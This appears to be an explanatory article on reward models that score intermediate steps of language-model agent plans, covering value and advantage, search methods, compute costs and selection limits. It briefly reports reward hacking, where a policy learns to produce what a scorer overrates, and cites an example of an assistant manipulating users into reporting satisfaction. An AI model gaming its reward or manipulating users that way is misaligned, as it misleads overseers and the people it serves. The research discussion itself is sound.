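# Reward models for scoring intermediate steps of language-model plans

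## What it means to score a step of a plan

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in an environment, such as searching the web, editing files or booking a flight, and reading the results. Because a language model samples its output, the agent can propose several different next actions or complete plans in the same situation, and some will be better than others. A second model, called a reward model or scorer, can score these candidates so that the system keeps the best one. It assigns a number or a preference to a single step, a partial plan or a finished attempt.

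A score of 0.8 on a step could mean that the step probably contains no mistake, that the task will probably succeed from here, or that the step made success much more likely. Researchers have built scorers of all three kinds, often under the same name, and a scorer can do well in one of these senses but badly in another.

### A long task with one reward at the end

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for making decisions in sequence while seeing only part of the situation. The task begins with an instruction u and a first observation o₀. The agent takes an action a₀, the environment returns an observation o₁, the agent takes a₁, and so on until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit. The full record is the trajectory:

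τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ)

A step is one action, along with any reasoning the model writes before it. The state s is the history up to a given moment, and the policy π is the model that proposes the next action from that state. When the trajectory ends, the environment returns one reward r between 0 and 1 for how well the agent completed the task.

Suppose an agent is told to book a flight and a hotel for given dates within a given budget. It searches, compares options, reads the conditions and pays, and then a program checks whether the right bookings exist. If they don't, all of the roughly twelve steps share a reward of 0, even if the agent typed a wrong date at step three and did everything after that competently. A successful trajectory can also contain a mistake that the agent later repaired. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check the result, as the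 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but they do not show which step caused the success or failure.

Credit assignment is the long-standing name for this difficulty in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) calls it the central open problem for tool-using agents whose only reward is a check of the final state. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) includes 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026.

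### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model scores only the finished trajectory. It takes the instruction and the full trajectory as input and estimates the probability that the attempt satisfied the instruction. Its training data are easy to collect because developers can let the policy attempt many tasks and label each trajectory with its final reward.

A process reward model judges each step, or each partial trajectory. In the common form that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give, the score after step t is

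rₜ = σ( f(x, s₁, …, sₜ) )

where x is the task, s₁ to sₜ are here the steps so far, f is a neural network and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two kinds of model differ in grain more than in nature. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) makes this formal by defining a process reward model as a function that cuts a trajectory into pieces and gives each piece a reward. An outcome reward model is then the trivial case with a single piece.

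Some scorers have had no special training. A prompted judge is a general language model given one step, or several side by side, and asked to score or compare them.

These definitions don't specify what a step's score should measure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes process reward models as related to value functions and typically harder to learn than outcome reward models. The relation to value functions causes much of the confusion in this literature, so the terms need exact definitions.

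### Value, action value and advantage

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy π makes every later choice:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(τ) | s, a, then π ]

The value V(s) is the expected final reward from state s before the agent has chosen its action. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

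V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

The advantage is the difference between the two, and measures how much an action raises or lowers the agent's prospects:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q and V are probabilities of success. They cannot be observed directly but can be estimated from rollouts, which are continuations that the policy samples from a given point to the end of the task.

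Say the trip-booking agent has found a suitable flight. It can now check whether the hotel has rooms (step A) or immediately buy the non-refundable ticket (step B). Six of eight rollouts after step A end in a complete booking, compared with two of eight after step B. So Q is 6/8 = 0.75 for A and 2/8 = 0.25 for B. If the policy picks each step half the time, V = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the advantages are +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B.

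An estimate of 0.75 from only eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.15, so a smaller gap between the two steps could easily be noise.

These values also depend on the agent's policy. If the agent picked step A nine times in ten, V would rise to 0.70 and A's advantage would shrink to +0.05, even though the action and its consequences would be the same. The Q values would also be different for a more skilful agent that could rescue the trip after buying the ticket too early.

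Much of the interest in advantages comes from the fact that they can divide a trajectory's result among its steps with nothing left over. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, as Xi and colleagues assume. The value of the state after a step then equals the Q of that step, so the advantage is the change in value from one state to the next. When the advantages along a trajectory are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value at the start. *TRACE* (2026), a training method for agents, similarly computes a value at each boundary between tool calls and credits each turn with the change.

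In real environments, the value can change for reasons other than the agent's step. If the last hotel room sells while the agent is comparing prices, the value drops, and a method that scores steps only by changes in value will penalize the comparison even though it was a sound step.

### Three meanings of a step score

A step score may measure correctness (whether the step is free of errors), value (how likely the plan is to succeed from here) or progress (how much the step raised the chance of success, also called the advantage). Suppose that in the trip example the agent has a third option, step C, which accurately restates the travel dates. Step C is correct, but it leaves the chance of success at 0.5, so its value is 0.5 and its progress is zero.

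| Step, from a state with V = 0.5 | Contains an error? | Chance of success afterwards (Q) | Progress (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check that the hotel has rooms | No | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| B: buy the non-refundable ticket | No | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| C: restate the travel dates | No | 0.50 | 0 |

A scorer that checks only for errors has no basis for distinguishing these steps. Buying the ticket is unwise, but the agent hasn't misread anything or broken a rule.

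Value and progress, on the other hand, rank the three steps in the same order, because all three start from the same state and the advantage subtracts the same V from each. They can disagree only when a search compares steps from different states. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Rewarding Progress*. A search has two partial solutions and can keep only two after the next step. A candidate step from the more promising one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a candidate from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q keeps the harmful step because it started from a stronger position, and drops the weaker partial solution altogether. Setlur and colleagues concede that this will not matter in every problem, and not at all if the search can keep every candidate. When the budget is limited, they suggest adding progress to the score so that the search also explores.

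Measured progress also depends on which solver's success the scorer forecasts. A very capable solver can finish the problem from the point before or after a useless step, so its chance of success does not change and the measured progress is close to zero. Progress is also close to zero for a very weak solver, because it fails either way. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate "prover" policy, chosen because its success rate differs between the good and bad steps of the policy they want to improve. The prover can be weaker than that policy.

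Researchers disagree about what a process reward model is for. Setlur and colleagues want step scores that lead a search to right answers, and they argue that trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps can help. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) hold that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model that forecasts later success is a value model. They object to labels from rollouts because the policy can reach a right answer after a wrong step, or a wrong answer after a right one.

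They also trained scorers for mathematics problems on step labels from rollouts, a prompted judge and human annotators. When the scorers picked the best of eight finished solutions, average accuracy was 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels. These differences are small, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three at 66.2%, so the results are weak evidence for preferring any one source of labels. When the task was to find the first wrong step, the order reversed and the differences were large. On a measure that balances catching errors against false alarms, the scorers got 40.1 with rollout labels, 46.5 with judge labels and 56.5 with human labels, even though the human-labeled training set was less than a third the size of the others. A scorer trained on rollout labels, which reflect eventual success, can therefore choose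 solutions about as well as the others and still be poor at detecting mistakes.

The rule for converting rollouts into labels can also change what a step's score means. Zhang and colleagues tried soft labels, the share of eight completions that succeed, and hard labels, which count a step as correct if any of the eight succeeds. In the trip example, soft labels would give steps A and B 0.75 and 0.25, while hard labels would give both 1.

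### Origins in mathematical reasoning

Step scoring for language models developed in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of supervising the steps of a solution with supervising only its final answer. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sampled solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model needed only the known final answers.

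Choosing between the outcome model and the process model made little difference to final answers. When each helped select among 96 solutions sampled from the same language model, the selected answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. Uesato and colleagues also measured how many solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. The rate was 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters.

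The kind of supervision mattered more without a scorer. A policy trained only on whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers about as often as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but 19.8% of its correct answers came from solutions with faulty steps, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained policy. In one of these faulty solutions, to a problem about a man who changes his face mask every time he goes out, the model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

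One result from this study complicates the division between outcome and process models. The outcome model agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to learn to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics. They also trained the outcome model to predict after every step whether the full solution would end up right, so its score on an unfinished solution is an estimate of value in the sense above.

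*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and far more human labour. Its released dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The process model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities.

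The main test used 500 held-out problems with 1,860 sampled solutions to each. The solution that the process model ranked highest was correct on 78.2% of problems. The outcome model was only slightly better than a majority vote. The process model beat it at every number of samples, and the gap widened as the number grew.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not clean. The outcome model had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, while the process model had trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model supplied the labels and only the form of supervision varied. Process supervision gave better results at every dataset size. Its advantage also held on recent school and competition exams, where the process model's choice among 100 samples was right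 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome model. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier finding of near equality to scale, because in their own data a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

Their labelling instructions already separated correctness from progress. A step that was correct, reasonable and easy to verify counted as positive if it also moved towards the solution, and as neutral if it did not. In an early phase of the work, labellers built solutions one step at a time, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made almost no progress. Yet when the finished scorer picked among complete solutions, it made little difference whether neutral steps counted as good (78.2%) or bad (77.4%). Correct but useless steps seem to do harm while a plan is being built, but matter little when choosing among complete solutions.

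### How agent tasks differ from mathematics

Unlike a written solution to a mathematics problem, which comes entirely from the policy, an agent's trajectory also contains text from outside, such as search results, error messages and a customer's replies. A step can be wrong because the agent misread a tool's output, and a sound step can fail because a website is down. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a set of human-labelled agent trajectories, takes this into account in its labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or counterproductive. Reaching a dead page through a valid address gets 0. Inventing evidence, or repeating a failed action without a substantive change, gets −1. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it.

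Some actions can't be undone. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file, and contrast them with mathematical slips, which a solver can often repair by going back. Xi and colleagues focus on actions that can be reversed. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can usually press "back", so its actions have no clear-cut correctness. Scoring steps by value distinguishes these cases. A wrong click that adds one extra step barely lowers Q, while buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week may reduce it to zero. This works only if the final reward accounts for the damage. If a checker confirms only the hotel booking, it will not lower the value of a step that also sent a stranger the traveller's passport details.

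Irreversible actions also make value harder to estimate, because every rollout from a step has to start from the same state. Running eight rollouts from the middle of a proof only requires copying the text so far, but running eight from the middle of a booking requires a test environment that can be reset to the same state each time, which a live airline website can't be.

Exploration is another difference, because an agent often has to find out how its environment works before it can do anything useful. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that wants to post a comment and must first leave the page to log in. They argue from this example that a scorer should measure progress as well as value, but by the definitions above, the detour already has a high Q as long as the policy goes on to log in and return. The example is a stronger objection to scorers that reward looking close to the goal.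 Exploration can also go on too long. *JET* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about a code repository, forcing them to give an answer after every step and scoring each answer against a reference. On many questions, the average score levelled off while the agents kept calling tools. Each of those late calls could be faultless on its own and still add to the cost of the run without improving the answer.

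Agent tasks also usually allow several valid routes. The traveller's agent may book the hotel or the flight first, through one site or another. A scorer that learned from a single reference trajectory could mark down a good plan merely for differing from it. Mathematical problems can also have several valid proofs, but a reader can check each line of an unfamiliar proof by logic, whereas no comparable test shows whether a given page was worth opening.

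In 2022, Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can produce a good rating. They gave the example of an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction. Results from mathematics are therefore weak evidence that an outcome model for agents will learn to recognise good process without process feedback.

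### Choosing plans and training the policy

Zheng and colleagues divide the uses of process reward models into two kinds. The first is choosing among plans at inference time, without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the system samples N complete plans and keeps the one with the highest score. In tree search, it branches from partial plans and uses the scores to decide which branches to extend. The second use is training, where the scores serve as rewards for updating the policy.

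Much current training scores each attempt at a task relative to a group of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average stands in for the value of the starting state, so GRPO does not need a separate value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that such a model would typically be as large as the policy.

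When only a final reward is available, such training gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage, including the mistakes in a successful attempt. *TRACE* and many other methods try to give each turn separate credit instead. Finer credit does not automatically help. *Coverage, Not Targeting* distributed the same final advantage over the steps in different ways, with no new information about which steps had mattered, and found that spreading it evenly worked better than concentrating it by a rule of thumb. A step score has to carry real information about the step to improve on equal credit.

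To choose between steps A and B, a system needs only their order, so the relevant fault is selection error, the probability that the scorer prefers the worse of two candidates. In training, the sign and size of each score also matter, because they determine how strongly the policy shifts towards or away from a step. Training also updates the policy many thousands of times, and the policy can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Searching through enough candidates can have the same effect without any training, because the more plans the search examines, the more likely it is to find one that the scorer badly misjudges.

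## How step scores are used to choose among candidate plans

A system that chooses among plans can run its scorer when the plans are finished, after every step, or whenever it has to decide which partial plan to extend. Each option requires a different kind of score and a different amount of computation.

An agent can rarely try every plan, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. If the trip-booking agent considers five options at each of twelve steps, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, complete plans. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that language-model systems now use to explore a small part of the tree of possible plans. These include beam search, best-first search and many variants of Monte Carlo tree search, with best-of-N as a simpler alternative.

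### Best-of-N over finished plans

Best-of-N keeps the highest-rated of N complete plans. It requires only one score per plan, so an outcome reward model is enough. With a process reward model, the system must combine each plan's step scores into a single number before it can compare plans.

To generate N candidate plans of T steps each, the policy proposes N × T steps. The scorer runs only N times because it can read a whole plan and return all the step scores at once. For example, sixteen plans of twelve steps take 192 policy calls and 16 scorer calls. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that the policy can also generate the plans in parallel, so extra plans add computation but very little waiting time.

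The main drawback of scoring only complete plans is waste. A plan that goes wrong at step two still continues to step twelve before the scorer evaluates it, and the system can't join the good start of one plan to the good ending of another.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a voting variant for multiple-choice questions, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This kind of voting is harder to apply to an agent that edits files or makes bookings, because two attempts may never end in exactly the same state.

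### Step-level beam search

Beam search scores plans before they are complete. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the policy samples N possible first steps and the scorer rates each one. The system keeps the best N/M, and the policy proposes M next steps for each, which brings the number of candidates back to N. This repeats until the plans are complete, and the system then chooses the plan with the best merged score. With N = 16 and M = 4, the system keeps four partial plans each round, and the policy proposes four next steps for each.

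The policy again proposes N × T steps, or 192 in the twelve-step example. The scorer now runs after each of these steps, so it also runs 192 times. Doubling either the number of candidates or the length of the plans doubles both counts.

The scorer has to rank unfinished plans of equal length, which outcome reward models don't learn to do. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on pairs of chatbot responses in which one complete response was better than the other. Given only the first five tokens (words or word fragments) of each response, the models scored the better one higher in just 57% of pairs. Given the first 50 tokens, they did so in 60% of pairs, still not far above chance.

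Xie and colleagues call the missing property "score consistency". If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its openings must also score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. They prove that a step-by-step search with such a scorer finds the highest-scoring response. The condition is very strict. If the best and worst responses share a first step, the first steps of all the responses ranked between them must have that same score. The proof only requires that no opening outscores the best response's opening of the same length, and for beam search it is enough that the best response's openings stay among the candidates it keeps.

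Beam search never returns to a plan it has dropped, so a scoring error can permanently eliminate a good plan. For example, a plan that begins with a necessary detour, such as leaving a page to log in, can be dropped in the first round if the reward model scores the detour too low.

### Best-first search with a queue

Best-first search can go back to a plan that it set aside earlier. It keeps unexplored partial plans in a queue ordered by score and always takes the highest-ranked one next, however long or short it is. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied the method to web agents. One round of their search works as follows:

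1. The system takes the highest-ranked state from the queue, and the scorer estimates its value from the instruction and the pages seen so far.
2. If this is the highest value yet, the system records the state as the best one found.
3. If the value reaches a set threshold, or the search has used up its budget of c states, the agent goes to the best state found and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, if the plan is still within the depth limit, the policy proposes b next actions. The agent tries each of them in the environment, and the resulting states join the queue.

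New states enter the queue with their parent state's score, and the scorer rates them only when their turn comes. Koh and colleagues chose to delay scoring because rating every new state at once would have required more backtracking. They set b, the number of actions tried from each state, to 5, the depth limit to 5 and the search budget c to 20. One search therefore tries at most 100 actions and scores at most 20 states, however wide or deep the tree is.

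Since the queue compares plans of different lengths, a score has to mean the same thing at every depth. An estimate of value meets this requirement, because a 70% chance of success is equally good after two steps or six. A running product of correctness probabilities shrinks as a plan grows, so it would push the search towards plans that have barely begun. The stopping threshold also needs scores with an absolute meaning, so a scorer that can only rank two states against each other would not be enough.

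A*, a related classic algorithm, orders the queue by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. Wei and colleagues describe versions for language models in which step scores contribute to the cost so far and a learned model predicts the remaining cost.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search explores the tree in repeated cycles and uses the results of earlier cycles to decide where to look next. For each action a in a state s, it stores the number of visits N(s, a) and the average result so far, Q(s, a). A cycle has these phases:

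1. Selection: from the starting state, the search moves down the tree, each time choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c (here not a budget) sets its size.
2. Expansion: when the search reaches a state without branches, the policy proposes b next steps.
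3. Simulation: the policy continues from there to the end of the task.
4. Evaluation: a checker or scorer rates the result.
5. Back-up: every action on the path gains one visit, and the new result enters its average.

Suppose the search has tried checking the hotel eight times, with an average result of 0.7, and buying the ticket twice, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, the selection scores are 0.7 + 0.54 = 1.24 for the hotel and 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57 for the ticket, so the search tries the ticket again. If the new result is 0.2, the ticket's average falls to 0.4 and its bonus to 0.89. After one more result of 0.2, the search would return to the hotel.

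A scorer that estimates value can replace the simulation. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, took this idea from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A trained value model rates each newly reached state, and the search backs up that estimate without playing the task to its end. They also multiplied the exploration bonus by the policy's own probability for the action, so that the search tries likely steps first. Their search reached a depth of 64 when each step was a single token and 50 in chess endgames, while earlier language-model tree searches had gone no deeper than 7 or 10 steps.

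When a search averages estimates for unfinished plans with the results of finished ones, the scorer must rate unfinished plans on the same scale as the final reward. A score for the correctness of the latest step would not be suitable because it doesn't estimate that reward.

The back-up rule also varies. Zeng and colleagues keep the highest result found below each node, whereas Feng and colleagues keep the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail test, such as programming, where one working program is enough. They recommend the average for mathematics, where results vary more. If the scorer is noisy, taking the maximum also preserves its largest overestimates.

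In some of the tree-search methods that Wei and colleagues survey, each node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, so the scorer never has to evaluate a partial plan.

### What the calls cost

The table shows the number of policy and scorer calls for a task of T = 12 steps. K, the number of cycles in Monte Carlo tree search, is typically 20 to 50 for agents, according to Wei and colleagues.

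| Procedure | Policy calls | Scorer calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N × T | N | N = 16: 192 and 16 |
| Beam search | N × T | N × T | N = 16: 192 and 192 |
| Best-first search | at most c × b | at most c | c = 20, b = 5: 100 and 20 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with simulations | at most K × (b + T − 1) | K | K = 30, b = 5: 480 and 30 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a value model | at most K × b | K | K = 30, b = 5: 150 and 30 |

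The low counts for best-first search and for the value model can understate the calls needed to complete a task, because a single search may stop well before the end. One of Feng and colleagues' methods searches, commits to one action and then searches again from the new state. If it ran a new search before each of the twelve actions without reusing the earlier tree, 150 policy calls would become 1,800, and 30 scorer calls would become 360.

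Calls also differ in how much computation they use. Wei and colleagues approximate the total as twice the policy's parameter count times the number of tokens it processes, plus the same product for the scorer, plus the computation for any final check. They report that using 20–30% of the computation for evaluation works well across studies. A single call in the table can also represent many samples. Koh and colleagues drew 20 outputs from the policy to find five candidate actions, and averaged 20 judgements from a prompted judge to score one state.

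A search that generates fewer tokens can still take longer. On grade-school mathematics problems, Feng and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds per problem for a tree search that generated 561 tokens, and 0.37 seconds for ten independent solutions with a scorer, which used about 1,000 tokens. The tree search was slower because it had to stop for value estimates, and Feng and colleagues had not yet optimised their code.

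The benefit of a wider search tree depends on the task. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Feng and colleagues raised the number of options per node from 6 to 50. Token use rose from 243 to 573 per puzzle, and the share solved rose from 41.6% to 74.5%. On the grade-school problems, going from 3 options to 10 raised token use from 460 to 824 but accuracy only from 49.2% to 51.7%. Feng and colleagues note that the early steps matter a great deal in the number puzzle, so more options there help keep a correct path in the tree.

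### Merging step scores into one plan score

The system also needs a rule for turning a list of step scores into one score for the plan. The rule can decide the winner even when the step scores stay the same, as these three plans show:

| Rule | Plan 1: 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 | Plan 2: 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | Plan 3: 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Plan 1 |
| Product | 0.342 | 0.273 | 0.320 | Plan 1 |
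| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Plan 2 |
| Last score | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Plan 3 |

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole plan is free of errors. The minimum, which rates a plan by its weakest step, also suits correctness scores. It makes sense for a proof, which a single error can invalidate, and for a rule that an agent must never break. It makes less sense when the agent can repair its mistakes. If plan 3's score of 0.5 stands for a wrong click that the agent then undid, taking the minimum still penalizes the plan as much as if the agent had not undone it.

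If the scores estimate value, the last score is the natural one to use, because it is based on the whole plan, while the earlier scores are outdated forecasts of the same result. On this reading, plan 1 looked excellent until its final step ruined it. Zhang and colleagues argue against multiplying values estimated from rollouts, because the estimates depend on one another. They also argue against taking the minimum, because a single forecast from the middle of a plan should not determine the plan's score.

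Progress scores should be summed. If all three plans start from a value of 0.5 and the scores in the table are values, plan 1's progress scores are +0.4, +0.05 and −0.55, which add up to −0.1. Plans 2 and 3 total +0.2 and +0.3. Ranking plans by these totals gives the same order as ranking them by their last scores, because the intermediate values cancel.

Taking the mean of the step scores makes sense when each step contributes separately to quality and a strong step can make up for a weak one, as with ratings of how efficient each step is, but it is risky when one bad step can make the whole plan fail. In the example, plan 1 has the highest mean even though its final step has the lowest score in the table.

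Results from mathematics mostly fit this account. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that using the last step's score did not work very well for scorers trained on human step labels but worked much better for those trained on rollouts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last score beat both the product and the minimum of the step scores for a scorer trained on the average success of rollouts. Zeng and colleagues trained their scorer on correctness labels for questions from many subjects and found that the minimum worked best.

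However, different ways of turning step scores into one overall score often perform similarly. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product when choosing among eight solutions. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 40.7% for the last score and 40.6% for the product with one policy, and 24.7% and 23.7% with another. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean performed slightly better than the minimum, but adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

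Using only the last score treats a process reward model as if it were an outcome reward model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that a process model used this way still selected better solutions than an actual outcome model. The paper suggests that the process model may have learned more about solutions in general from being trained on individual steps. If so, the benefit would come from the training rather than from using step scores at selection time.

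Multiplying step scores penalises longer plans. Twelve steps with scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.54, while three steps with scores of 0.85 multiply to 0.61, so the shorter plan is chosen even though each of its steps has a lower score. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect and gives the plans 0.95 and 0.85. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) examined how the choice among candidate solutions changes when a step is missing from the written reasoning. The choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. This shows that the product is less stable, but not that the geometric mean picks more correct answers. An agent's plans can vary widely in length, so multiplying their step scores could penalise useful checks because they add steps.

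### Branching in an environment

Like rollouts, tree search has to return to an earlier state and continue from there, which is hard when the agent's actions have changed files, web pages or databases.

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a program cannot save the environment's state at any given moment and restore it later, and if actions change that state in place. An agent in such an environment can't undo an action or try two actions from the same state. The paper's main example is a Docker container, an isolated software environment in which coding agents often work. The standard tool for saving a running container does not reliably preserve shared memory or the connections between running programs.

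The alternative is to start over and repeat the actions that led to the desired state. Koh and colleagues did this on simulated websites because a browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. With this method, an agent trying five actions from a state three steps deep may have to repeat fifteen earlier actions as well as take the five new ones. In software tasks, the repeated actions can include slow compilations and test runs. Zainullina and colleagues also warn that the same actions may not lead to the same state twice, since the outcome can depend on the clock, the scheduling of programs or outside systems.

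Containers are becoming less of an obstacle to tree search. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves an agent's environment while the agent waits for the language model's next response, and in favourable cases restores it within a few milliseconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies live sessions so that an agent can try alternatives without relaunching its tools from a saved file. However, restoring a container does not undo actions that have taken effect outside it, such as sending an email or making a card payment.

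Actions like these are dangerous during a search because the agent really carries out the branches it later rejects. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to predict which actions are destructive and stop the search from trying them.

Another option is to predict the result of an action without taking it, using a simulator or a world model, which is a model trained or prompted to predict how the environment will respond. In *R-WoM* (2025), the policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts a few steps ahead for each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Looking three steps ahead for five candidates means predicting fifteen steps before taking one real step. The scorer then judges predicted results, so a wrong prediction can mislead it even if its judgement is sound. Agents may also fail to make good use of a simulator, as *Current Agents Fail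 to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found when it gave them the option of simulating actions before committing to them.

Without a reset or a prediction, the agent can only compare possible next actions before it takes one. Zainullina and colleagues call this one-step lookahead. The policy samples K actions, the scorer estimates the action value of each, the agent carries out the best one, and the process repeats. A task of T steps needs K × T proposals and K × T scores but only T real actions. The added computation is modest because the policy has to read the agent's long history in any case, and this usually takes more computation than writing the short actions. However, scoring is harder than in Koh and colleagues' search because the scorer must judge each action before seeing its result.

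Best-of-N doesn't require saved intermediate states, so *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) treats it as the remaining way to use several attempts when the system can't save and restore states. It does need a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt. Coding agents can start again in new containers, but on a live airline website, each complete attempt could buy another ticket.

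### Scoring a written plan before execution

An agent can also write several plans and have them scored before it acts. In *GRASP* (2026), a prompted judge scores each plan from 0 to 100 on feasibility and how well it meets the task's constraints. The judge scores each plan separately so that mistakes in one cannot affect the score of another. The scores are comparable only if the judge applies the same scale every time, because its input does not include the other plans.

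Comparing written plans before execution takes little compute and risks no side effects, but the scorer can't use what the agent will learn during execution. A plan to buy a flight and then book a certain hotel may deserve a high score until a search shows that the hotel is full. A scorer that works during execution can lower its estimate then, and the agent can change course if it hasn't yet bought the ticket.

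The agent may also depart from the selected plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore measures a plan's quality separately from how closely the agent follows it. The judge rates quality using only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and is instructed to ignore anything that happened afterwards. This score measures whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it, not the chance that this agent will complete the task.

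*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) combines planning in advance with feedback. A world model predicts the response to each tool call, the agent revises its plan using these predictions, and the system selects a complete sequence of calls before running any of them. A scorer can then account for likely obstacles before the agent takes any real action, but only those the world model predicts.

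## What theory predicts when the scorer is imperfect

Every scorer makes mistakes. Probability theory and reinforcement learning give some idea of how much those mistakes hurt performance, though each prediction rests on assumptions that often don't hold in agent tasks.

### The ceiling on selection

If an agent's plans are good 10% of the time, and a pass/fail scorer passes 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, a passed plan is good only half the time. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are good and 900 are bad, and the scorer passes 90 of each.

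Now suppose the agent drafts eight plans and the system picks one at random from those that pass. Each plan passes with probability 0.18, so at least one of the eight passes with probability 1 − 0.82⁸ = 0.80. When at least one passes, the picked plan is good half the time, so the overall success rate is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. With a perfect scorer, the system would succeed whenever at least one of the eight plans is good, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

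Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If a is the probability that a plan is both good and passed, and s is the probability that it is passed at all, the success rate with N plans is

S(N) = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, which here is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

| Plans drafted | Success with this scorer | Success with a perfect scorer |
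|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 57% |
| 16 | 48% | 81% |
| 32 | 50% | 97% |

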